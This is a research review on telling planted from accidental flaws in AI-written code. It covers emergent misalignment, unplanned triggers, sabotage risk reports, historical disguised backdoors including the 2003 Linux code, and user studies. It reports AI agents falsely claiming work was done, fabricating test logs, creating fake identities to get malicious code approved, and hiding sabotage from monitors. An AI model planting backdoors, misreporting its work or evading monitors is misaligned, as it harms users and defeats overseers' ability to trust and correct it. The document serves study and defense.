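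They present early stopping as a remedy, since it lets a developer teach a model a narrow task without the side effects. But the same result means that a model could have learned to write insecure code and show no sign of it in conversation. If an attacker stopped the training early enough, tests of the model's general behaviour would miss the problem.

### The same code with a different purpose

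The most informative part of Betley and colleagues' study is a control that kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

Both datasets contained the same answers, so the code itself can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues proposed that the difference depends on what the code implies about the assistant. Someone who adds a vulnerability to a stranger's program without telling them is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one at a teacher's request is not.

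A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that training makes the model act like whichever kind of author would best explain the examples. For each example, the odds of a malicious author over a helpful one change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{insecure code} \mid \text{malicious author, request})}{P(\text{insecure code} \mid \text{helpful author, request})}$$

If the user didn't ask for insecure code, a malicious author might write it 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, so the factor is 9. If the user did ask, both would write it about 90% of the time, so the factor is 1 and the example contains no evidence of malice. These percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that training follows this rule exactly. But the calculation shows why the same code can have different effects, because the evidence about the author's purpose depends on the code and the request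 together.

Tan and colleagues found that the educational models wrote insecure code at about the same rate as the others but didn't generalise from it in the same way. An observer who saw only the code would have had little basis for telling the two kinds of model apart, although only one kind gave alarming answers elsewhere.

Two later studies complicate the result. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and asked it the usual eight questions, first unchanged and then inside a message about preparing materials for a class. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model.

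| Source | Model | Training data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure | Eight selected | 20% |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Educational | Eight selected | Near 0% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Educational | Eight selected, classroom wording | 7.1% |
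| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Educational | Eight selected, classroom wording | 0.3% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure | Eight selected | 1.8–5.2% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | Educational | Eight selected | 4.5–8.0% |

The studies used different judges and filters, so only rows from the same study are comparable. In GPT-4.1, the educational framing seems to have confined the misalignment to certain prompts instead of preventing it. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with either wording, so the classroom message alone didn't cause it.

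In Nadaf's small model, the expected difference between the two datasets didn't appear, and the educational version scored slightly worse. This is only weak evidence of a reversal, because each figure comes from 400 answers to the same eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be similar. Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers. This more sensitive measurement favoured the original claim, since the insecure dataset would raise the probability more than the educational one, but the difference was only about 7% of the increase common to both.

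The control result is therefore best supported for GPT-4o. It shows that a model can learn different things from identical code depending on the code's apparent purpose, but not that this effect is equally strong in every model.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

The leading explanation involves *personas*, the kinds of character that a model can imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was especially influential. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the harmfully trained models.

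To find the origin of such features, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text associated with them and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. This is consistent with the idea that a model continues whatever kind of text it seems to be in, including text a villain might write.

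Nadaf tested the persona account by blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, the block also kept the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour. The misaligned answers may have disappeared because the model had not learned the behaviour from which it would have generalised, so this result is weaker evidence for the persona account than it first appears.

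Some researchers doubt that training data must be malicious to cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on data about odd but harmless tastes. In one case, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another team's study of misaligned code. If data about unusual taste in art has as large an effect as insecure code, the low misalignment rates in small models may be due to disruption by any strange training data.

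That comparison combines results from different experiments, so it can't settle the question. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a more uniform test on eight open models and 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained controls on the same requests with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning itself is probably not the cause. They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, and they describe the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested.

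On the persona account, a model could produce harmful code that nobody asked for and no attacker chose. If a developer's training data accidentally contained many unexplained vulnerabilities, a large model might come to imitate a malicious author. A vulnerability it then wrote would be planted, rather than accidental, if the imitation involved choosing the flaw for its effect. The experiments on emergent misalignment don't test this, because they mostly score conversation and often exclude answers that contain code.

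### Triggers that nobody designed

Developers could try to fix a misaligned model by adding good training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues checked whether such remedies remove the behaviour or only hide it.

Researchers first trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples. With this prompt, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

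The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on good conversations. After 10,000 good examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about a tenth as often without it. This worked much better than mixing the two kinds of data, and the remaining effect is small, but a standard test without the coding prompt would have missed most of it.

The model had learned to associate bad behaviour with code-like prompts because that was where bad behaviour appeared in its training data, although no one had chosen the Python format as a trigger. In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones contained fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip.

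These results show that a trigger can form without anyone installing it whenever the harmful training examples have something in common. Harmful output that appears only with some irrelevant phrase is therefore weaker evidence of an attacker than it might seem. The gaps that CrowdStrike and others reported for political customers could in principle arise this way too, although none of these experiments tested political names.

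### Laboratory tests of ordinary models

Researchers built or altered all of these models to misbehave. The experiments show that models can be made to plant flaws under particular conditions, but not how many deployed models have planted flaws, which would require testing the deployed models.

AI companies have their own reasons to study models that write harmful code. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code and to generate training data for their successors, and it lists deliberately inserted bugs as one way a model could undermine this work. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, including a model hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.

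METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is decent evidence against open sabotage but poor evidence against disguised flaws. A hidden backdoor causes no incident until someone uses it, and even then an investigator may mistake it for an ordinary vulnerability.

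According to NDTV, Anthropic concedes part of this in its report, where it expects narrow misbehaviour, such as backdoors from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". A model with such a backdoor would behave well in nearly every test, as the sleeper agents did.

Later assessments have been mixed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The assessment covers deception, cooperation with misuse and other misconduct, so it doesn't measure how often the models plant flaws. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the system card, reports that in one sabotage test a monitor with access to the model's reasoning missed nothing, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Tests of this kind usually instruct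 the model to attempt sabotage, in which case they measure how well it can hide a flaw, not how often it would plant one unprompted.

For the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) describes a model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute.

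The fake identities are better evidence of purpose than any vulnerability rate, because they have no plausible use except to get the code accepted. They show that a current model can choose deceptive actions that serve a goal. But the model was carrying out unauthorised actions with openly malicious code, which is quite different from leaving a subtle flaw in a program a customer ordered.

Even a large test of ordinary coding could miss such flaws. If a trigger occurs in one prompt out of 800, as in the earlier example, and always produces a planted flaw, a test with 1,000 random prompts would contain no trigger about 29% of the time. Otherwise it would usually contain one or two, and the planted flaws would be mixed in with the hundred or more accidental ones that a model with a 10% flaw rate produces anyway.

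## Studies of reviewers and past cases of disguised backdoors

If a model planted flaws in its code, reviewers would have to distinguish them from its accidental errors. Programmers faced this problem long before models wrote code, because people have disguised backdoors as mistakes.

### A mistyped comparison in Linux

In November 2003, somebody added two lines to a copy of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system:

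```c
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

In C, `==` compares two values, while `=` changes the first to match the second. The first line uses `=` to set the current user's number to 0, where `==` would only have checked it. User 0, known as root, can do anything on the machine, so any program that called this function with an unusual pair of options would have gained complete control. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) notes that even an expert, reading casually, would take the lines for harmless error checking.

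The change was discovered through a routine comparison, not from the code itself. The developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper, and an automatic process exported it to a second system, CVS, for people who didn't want to use BitKeeper. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) told the kernel's mailing list that the comparison had flagged a file in the CVS copy. The file's three latest changes lacked the usual pointer to the master record and carried the name of a well-known developer, David Miller, who denied making them.

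McVoy at first called the incident "not a big deal". When another developer asked to see the changed lines, McVoy posted them without spotting the backdoor. Two readers recognised it within half an hour.

The lines contain some evidence of intent. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) argues that this function, which waits for another process to finish, has no reason to deal with the user's identity. A commenter on Freedom to Tinker pointed out that if the `=` were a typo, the corrected line would forbid a harmless combination of options, and only for root. A developer on the mailing list also noticed that the next line of the function overwrites the error code, so the corrected check would have had no effect.

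A useful test for any suspected typo is to correct it and check whether the resulting code has a purpose. The test doesn't help with `verify=False`, because the code still makes sense without that option.

The circumstances were stronger evidence of intent than the code. A programmer might type `=` for `==` by accident, but this change had also bypassed the approval process, someone had apparently broken into the server, and the author's name seems to have been forged. Nobody identified the culprit, and Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that the change never appeared in a release.

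Freedom to Tinker contrasts this with a serious security bug that entered Debian, a version of Linux, in 2006 and was probably not a backdoor. A maintainer had removed code that made encryption keys unpredictable, because a testing tool produced warnings about it. The bug reached users and did far more damage than the 2003 attempt, but the maintainer had asked about the change beforehand on a public mailing list, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

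### A contest for deniable bugs

Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants wrote short, readable programs that secretly did something malicious. *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015) describes the contest's purpose as raising awareness. *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (XcottCraver, 2014) gives the rules for one round, which offered extra points for bugs that would be "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error".

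The Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* describes a round with over 40 entries. The task was to write a program that calculates how closely two users of a social network are connected, while secretly giving the attacker access to everyone. Alex Olson's winning program had only 54 lines. One file reserved too little space for a number that another file wrote, so the excess spilled into the next field, which held the distance between the users. This made an attacker whose account name began with three exclamation marks appear closely connected to every user.

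The judges called this entry plausibly deniable, and mismatched types are a common mistake in C. Another entrant used an obscure feature of the language to hide working code inside what looked like a comment. The judges thought anyone who found it would know it was deliberate.

The Underhanded C Contest shows that a skilled programmer can write a backdoor that experts accept as a plausible mistake. It doesn't show how often such backdoors would fool experts, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious and had no honest bugs to compare them with. The contest's site also suggests that people may have planted some of the exploitable bugs found in real software.

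### The Minnesota "hypocrite commits"

In the 2003 mailing-list discussion, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o warned that someone could hide a security hole in an emailed change that claimed to fix a bug. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried roughly this in August 2020. They sent Linux developers flawed changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", under false names to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws.

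University of Minnesota researchers submitted five changes to the Linux kernel from two fake accounts, according to an LWN report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. LWN reported that one was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. Another was supposed to contain a bug, but the researchers made a mistake and the change was valid. The other three contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because of the bug.

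The dispute broke out in April 2021 over different changes from those in the first experiment. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that the university's researchers said these changes came from a new automatic code analyser. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that they were clearly wrong and banned the university. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* describes the analyser as a separate project, but the first experiment had given the maintainers reason to be suspicious of any bad change from the same group.

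They also began to remove the university's earlier work because, according to a notice, commits from the university's addresses had been submitted in "bad faith". That work amounted to nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. In an exchange quoted in Machek's *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), the kernel developer Kees Cook agreed that the notice's wording should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes.

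Cook, speaking for the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, said the vast majority of the changes seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). The board then reviewed 435 earlier changes, judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. So this group's honest mistakes outnumbered its three working planted bugs by at least 13 to 1. None of the planted bugs reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

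The researchers themselves said which changes they had planted, and this did most to settle the question of intent. Even establishing who had written what was difficult. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the board's findings but added an account the board had missed, which a visiting student had used to send four changes.

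### The xz Utils backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian took about half a second longer than they should have. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone had added a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

An account called Jia Tan had contributed to XZ Utils for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the original maintainer to accept help. The malicious program was in compressed test files, where unreadable data looks normal. The script that unpacked it was in the official download but not in the public repository, where other programmers would have looked.

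What Freund found could not have been an accident. Landwehr and colleagues' argument that nobody writes a Trojan horse by mistake applies to a hidden program with its own unpacking script. But the same account had also made small changes that don't prove intent by themselves. A stray full stop in a build file made a test fail every time, which switched off a protection that limits what the program can do. In 2021 the account had replaced a safe printing function with a less safe one in another project, libarchive. The libarchive developers reversed that change in 2024, but nobody has established whether it was malicious.

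### What these cases suggest about models

These cases probably make planted flaws look easier to expose than they are, because they include only attempts that someone discovered. If a trusted programmer had submitted one insecure line through the normal process, with no delay or missing record to attract attention, people would probably have taken it for a bug.

For a coding assistant, the equivalent of an approval record would be a log of the model version, the full prompt and any software that altered the answer. This could expose an outsider who tampered with the tool. It would be less useful if the model itself deliberately produced the flaw, because the log would contain a normal request and an answer from the expected model. Investigators can also give the same model thousands of other tasks, which they can't do with a person. The results would be roughly equivalent to a record of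 a programmer's past conduct.

### A user study with tampered code

Ordinary users of coding assistants rarely check such records, so their protection depends largely on noticing flaws in the code. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether users do so, using an attack in which a third party tampers with a victim's ChatGPT settings or browser so that the victim receives insecure code. Eight people took part in the settings version and 13 in the browser version. Most were graduate students with formal security training.

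Each participant used ChatGPT to write two Python programs, one to store and display website comments and one to encrypt text. They had no time limit and usually spent about half an hour on the programs. Seven of the eight people in the settings group and 10 of the 13 in the browser group submitted code that still contained both injected vulnerabilities.

The groups are so small that the true rates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 47% to 99.7% for the settings group and 46% to 95% for the browser group. The study therefore can't show which version of the attack is more effective.

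The researchers say these 17 participants did not notice the vulnerabilities, but the study measured what people submitted rather than what they noticed. A participant could have noticed a weakness and left it in because the task was only an exercise. One participant in an earlier trial wrote that they would have done more research for a real assignment.

Four of the 21 participants submitted clean code, but this doesn't show that they noticed the flaws. One had typed everything by hand, which bypassed the browser attack. Another saw that the wrong text had been pasted but assumed it was left over from the previous participant. The researchers attributed the other two cases to shortcomings in the attack. None of the 21 therefore seems to have recognised an injected vulnerability, so the true recognition rate under these conditions is probably below about 16%.

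The browser version is also an unusual test of code review because the ChatGPT page displayed the original code, and the vulnerable version appeared only when the participant pasted it elsewhere. A participant could have read the displayed code carefully, correctly judged it safe, and still submitted a vulnerable program.

Participants did better in an earlier trial of the browser attack, where the researchers classed 4 of 22 as having resisted it. One spotted a database vulnerability and asked ChatGPT to avoid it, and another compared the pasted code with the displayed code and found that they differed. The researchers left this trial out of their main results because they improved the attack afterwards. If the improvements had made no difference, there would still have been about a 14% chance that all four resisters would be in the earlier trial.

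Participants who said they had considered malicious output missed fewer vulnerabilities (r = −0.44, p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that awareness helps, because the researchers examined nine such correlations. If none of the nine factors mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about 37% of the time. The question also came after the programming tasks, so participants who had noticed something odd may have been more likely to say they had considered an attack.

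The study had no control group with an untampered ChatGPT, so it can't show how many of these vulnerabilities would have appeared anyway. In a separate test, the researchers found that ChatGPT produced some types of vulnerability without any tampering.

### Confidence in assisted code

An older experiment suggests that coding assistants can make people overconfident. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 people, 33 of whom could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks but were more likely to believe it was secure.

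*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller effect on security. In that study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both experiments used models now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

The newer evidence on confidence is limited. In Ryu and colleagues' study of 21 people, more confident participants missed slightly more vulnerabilities (r = 0.19), but with so small a sample the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.57. That range is compatible with Perry and colleagues' result, with no relationship, and with confident people missing somewhat fewer vulnerabilities. Ryu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Oh, Lee and colleagues in which many developers accepted insecure suggestions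 from a poisoned assistant and did not know such attacks were possible.

### Incidents with coding agents

Coding agents also report on their own work, and a false report can discourage a user from checking the code. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports filed by users) from the repositories of 13 code models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Three people read these and confirmed 547 incidents.

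The researchers sorted the incidents into 33 types and allowed several labels per incident. Two annotators trained on 100 issues and then labelled 30 and 39 more, reaching kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author's labels. Three of the labels concern misleading reports:

| Label | Incidents | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 86 | The agent claims to have done or investigated something, with no evidence that it did |
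| Fabrication | 53 | The agent produces false evidence, such as an invented test log |
| False assurance | 50 | The agent presents flawed or unchecked work as reliable |

In one incident labelled deception, a user told an agent to add new code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent falsely said it had undone the change. In a case of false assurance, an agent described code as ready for use although it contained 16 serious database vulnerabilities.

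These incidents don't show that the models intended to deceive. Al Hasan and Biswas say explicitly that they use "deception" to describe a pattern in the output and are not making a claim about the model's intentions. But they also write that agents "feign task completion" and mask their failures, which suggests a purpose that their data can't establish.

The public reports rarely include a record of the agent's internal steps and often leave out the exact prompt. A false claim of finished work could come from a command that failed without an error message, outdated information, or training that rewarded confident reports of success. The high agreement between raters (kappa) doesn't rule out these causes, because the definition they used doesn't require the agent to have a goal.

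A model trained on many programming sessions can invent a plausible test log in the same way as it invents a plausible package name, although the log may look more deliberate because its obvious use is to persuade somebody. It would be stronger evidence of intent if the same agent invented logs mainly when the context suggested that nobody would check them. Showing this requires a controlled experiment rather than a collection of complaints.

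Some agents appeared to confess. One broke a user's program, invented a history of changes to explain the crash, and later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. The same model produced that statement after the failure was discovered, so it isn't independent evidence of what caused the earlier output.

These counts also don't measure how often agents make false reports, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, users are more likely to report dramatic failures, and many of the incidents come from a few popular tools such as Claude Code. When the researchers examined 15 incidents in more detail, they attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software around it.

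The study is still useful as a record of what users notice and report. Only one of the 547 incidents involved an invented package, presumably because users rarely think such an obvious failure is worth reporting as a safety problem. A well-disguised vulnerability would probably be missing because users would not notice it. None of the 33 types is for planted flaws, so a planted flaw that a user did report would appear under a label such as "insecure practices", which covers 41 incidents.

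### Noticing, judging exploitability and judging intent

A reviewer who looks for sabotage has three separate tasks. One is to notice that something is wrong with the code, another is to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, and the last is to judge whether somebody planted it. Researchers have measured them very unevenly:

| Task | What would count as success | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
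| Noticing a flaw | The reviewer points to it without help | Indirect, from the code that Ryu and colleagues' participants submitted |
| Judging it exploitable | The reviewer's verdict matches the result of a real attack | Yu and colleagues compared scanners with working exploits, but not human reviewers |
| Judging it planted | The reviewer separates planted from accidental flaws of the same kind | None of the studies of generated code described here |

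Reviewers can stop a harmful change without recognizing the flaw in it. McVoy's checks flagged the 2003 change before anyone knew what it did. In the Minnesota study, maintainers rejected some planted bugs for unrelated reasons, which protected the kernel but doesn't show that they noticed the bugs.

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, because the search may not have reached the relevant part of the program. A reviewer who dismisses a planted flaw as harmless may therefore be wrong and never find out.

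*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* comes closest to testing the third task. Its reviewers searched for tampered training data by looking for odd triggers, but they did not have to decide whether an ordinary-looking vulnerability was an accident.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that injected vulnerabilities may be harder to spot because they don't appear in the situations where human programmers usually make mistakes. If so, that unusual context might also help a reviewer recognise them as planted. But the researchers didn't ask participants about this, and this clue wouldn't help against an attacker who chose a common flaw.

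### A blinded test of intent

To test whether people can tell planted flaws from accidental ones, researchers would need programs with flaws of known origin. The accidental flaws could come from an untampered model. The planted ones could come from a copy of that model instructed to hide a vulnerability, or from skilled programmers like those in the Underhanded C Contest. Researchers would need to pair each planted flaw with an accidental one of the same type and severity, in a program that does the same task equally well. Otherwise reviewers could score well by calling the worst bugs deliberate.

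The reviewers should also see programs without flaws and shouldn't know how many of each kind there are. They would first report any problem they found and say whether it was exploitable. The researchers would then ask how likely it was that someone had planted it, since asking earlier would prompt reviewers to look for sabotage. Finally, the researchers could point out any flaw a reviewer had missed and ask again, to test whether people can judge intent even when they don't find the flaw themselves.

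Half of the reviewers could see only the code, while the other half could also see the request, the change history and the test results. If the Linux and xz cases are a good guide, the second group should do much better. Reviewers would have to agree to take part, which the Linux maintainers in the Minnesota experiment had not done. The advisory board's report on that affair, which LWN summarises in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, recommends a guide to best practices.

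A reviewer who guesses would be right half the time on an even mix of planted and accidental flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, the researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 194$$

independent judgements for each group of reviewers. They would need more in practice, because judgements by the same person or about the same program tend to agree.

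Planted flaws are presumably much rarer outside the laboratory, so even good reviewers would be wrong most of the times they judged a flaw to be planted. If one flaw in 1,000 was planted, and reviewers correctly identified 70% of planted flaws but mistook 20% of accidental ones for planted, only about one in 286 of the flaws they judged to be planted would actually be so.

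## Evidence from inside the model and from its stated reasoning

Anyone who has a model's weights can record what it computes while it writes code. If accidental and deliberate flaws left different traces in those computations, an investigator could tell them apart even when the code was identical. Shi and colleagues expect such a difference. They suggest that a model that misleads as a side effect of training may still encode the right answer internally, while one that misleads strategically should also encode what the user believes and how a false belief would help.

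### Uncertainty

A model that is guessing will often change its answer when asked again. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature*, called semantic entropy, that uses this to find likely hallucinations. It samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is

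$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a programmer asks a model ten times which package reads a certain file format. Five answers recommend one package, three recommend another and two recommend a third, so $H$ is 1.03. If all ten answers recommend the same package, $H$ is 0, even if their wording differs. Grouping by meaning is important for code because two programs can use different variable names and still do the same thing.

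Semantic entropy measures consistency, so it misses any error that a model makes every time. Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of the invented package names they retested appeared in all ten repetitions, which gives an entropy of 0 for the choice of package. Entropy would also be 0 for a name an attacker planted to appear every time, or for a model's choice to switch off a certificate check if it always did so.

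When a flaw appears only sometimes, the entropy depends on how often it appears. If the answers differ only in whether they contain the flaw, $H$ rises from 0.49 at a flaw rate of 19% to 0.59 at 27.2%. Neither the entropy nor the flaw rate is enough to identify what caused the rise.

Newer research estimates uncertainty from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* describes classifiers that use these numbers to predict whether a finished program will pass its tests. The paper reports results as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

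Classifiers that read four open models' activations at the last token of the code scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. They scored 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench tasks with short instructions, which depend more on libraries. Classifiers trained on the algorithmic problems and tested on these library tasks scored 0.58 to 0.65. When a program was already known to be wrong, the best classifier ranked a faulty line among the three most likely candidates 81% of the time.

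This could help a programmer find ordinary bugs, but it is a poor way to look for disguised exploits. The training labels come from tests of whether the code works. A program with `verify=False` would normally pass them, so the classifier would learn to label it correct.

### Signals of unfamiliar names and insecure code

Models also seem to encode whether they recognize a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma models that distinguish known from unknown films, cities, songs and athletes. Changing the strength of these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about a well-known name or invent facts about an unknown one.

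If package names work the same way, an investigator could check whether a model's internal state marked an invented package as unfamiliar before the model recommended it. A positive result would suggest that the model had some indication the name was wrong, but it could still have been guessing, which training often rewards. The check would not help with `verify=False`, because the library and the option are both real and familiar.

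Other classifiers predict code security directly. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* uses them to predict, from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, whether the code it is about to write will both work and be secure. The mean score was 0.753 for weaknesses that involve missing input checks and 0.674 for those that depend on a single local choice, such as an unsafe option. `verify=False` would belong to the second group.

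These were ordinary models with nothing planted in them, responding to prompts with small random changes. A model's internal activity can therefore partly predict a vulnerability before the model writes it, even when the vulnerability is accidental. An investigator who found such an early signal might easily mistake it for evidence of a plan.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested whether vulnerabilities in code can be detected from a model's activations as it reads the code. A classifier trained on four types of weakness scored 147 vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions, all involving types of weakness not in its training data. It gave the vulnerable version the higher risk score in 61–67% of pairs, depending on the model, while chance would give 50%.

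When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases. A model can therefore contain some information about a flaw but fail to report it. Concealment is an unlikely explanation because the models were fairly small (7 to 33 billion parameters), had no incentive to protect the code, and were asked directly.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

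To call a false statement a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's belief by its consistent answers to neutral questions. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client who would benefit from a false claim. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the statement to be believed.

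The benchmark has 1,500 examples. For each one, the researchers ask the model about the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A model judge extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. Models that evade the question or have no consistent belief don't count as lying. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic procedure matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

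Ten prominent models from early 2025 lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show why a test of factual accuracy can't replace a test of honesty.

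MASK doesn't test code, and it leaves out lies of omission, which a missing security check would resemble. It also builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios instead of checking whether the model has it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also takes intent from the prompt, and counts an answer as a lie if the model knows the truth and has been given an incentive to say something false. Someone investigating a suspicious line of code can't assume intent in this way, because they still have to establish it.

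Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that all the lies in the MASK benchmark are attempts to deceive. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always said it was Gemini.

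A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. If a model has accepted a false premise, it is not lying when it contradicts the answers it gives to neutral prompts.

### Asking a model about its own code

Researchers could apply the same idea to code. They would collect a function that the model wrote for an ordinary request, show it to the same model in a fresh conversation, and ask several times, in different words, whether the function verifies the server's certificate. They would also test the function with a real attack to establish whether it is vulnerable. If the model had described the function as secure but now consistently calls it insecure, it would have contradicted itself.

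The contradiction could have an innocent explanation. The original request might have mentioned a test server with a self-signed certificate, for which turning off the certificate check is a common workaround. Without that context, the model would be right to call the same line unsafe. To rule this out, the researcher would have to carry over every relevant fact from the first conversation while leaving out the incentive to mislead.

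A model may know the relevant facts and still fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions about scientists that required choosing between two candidates. Separate questions tested whether the model knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. One configuration of Claude answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors.

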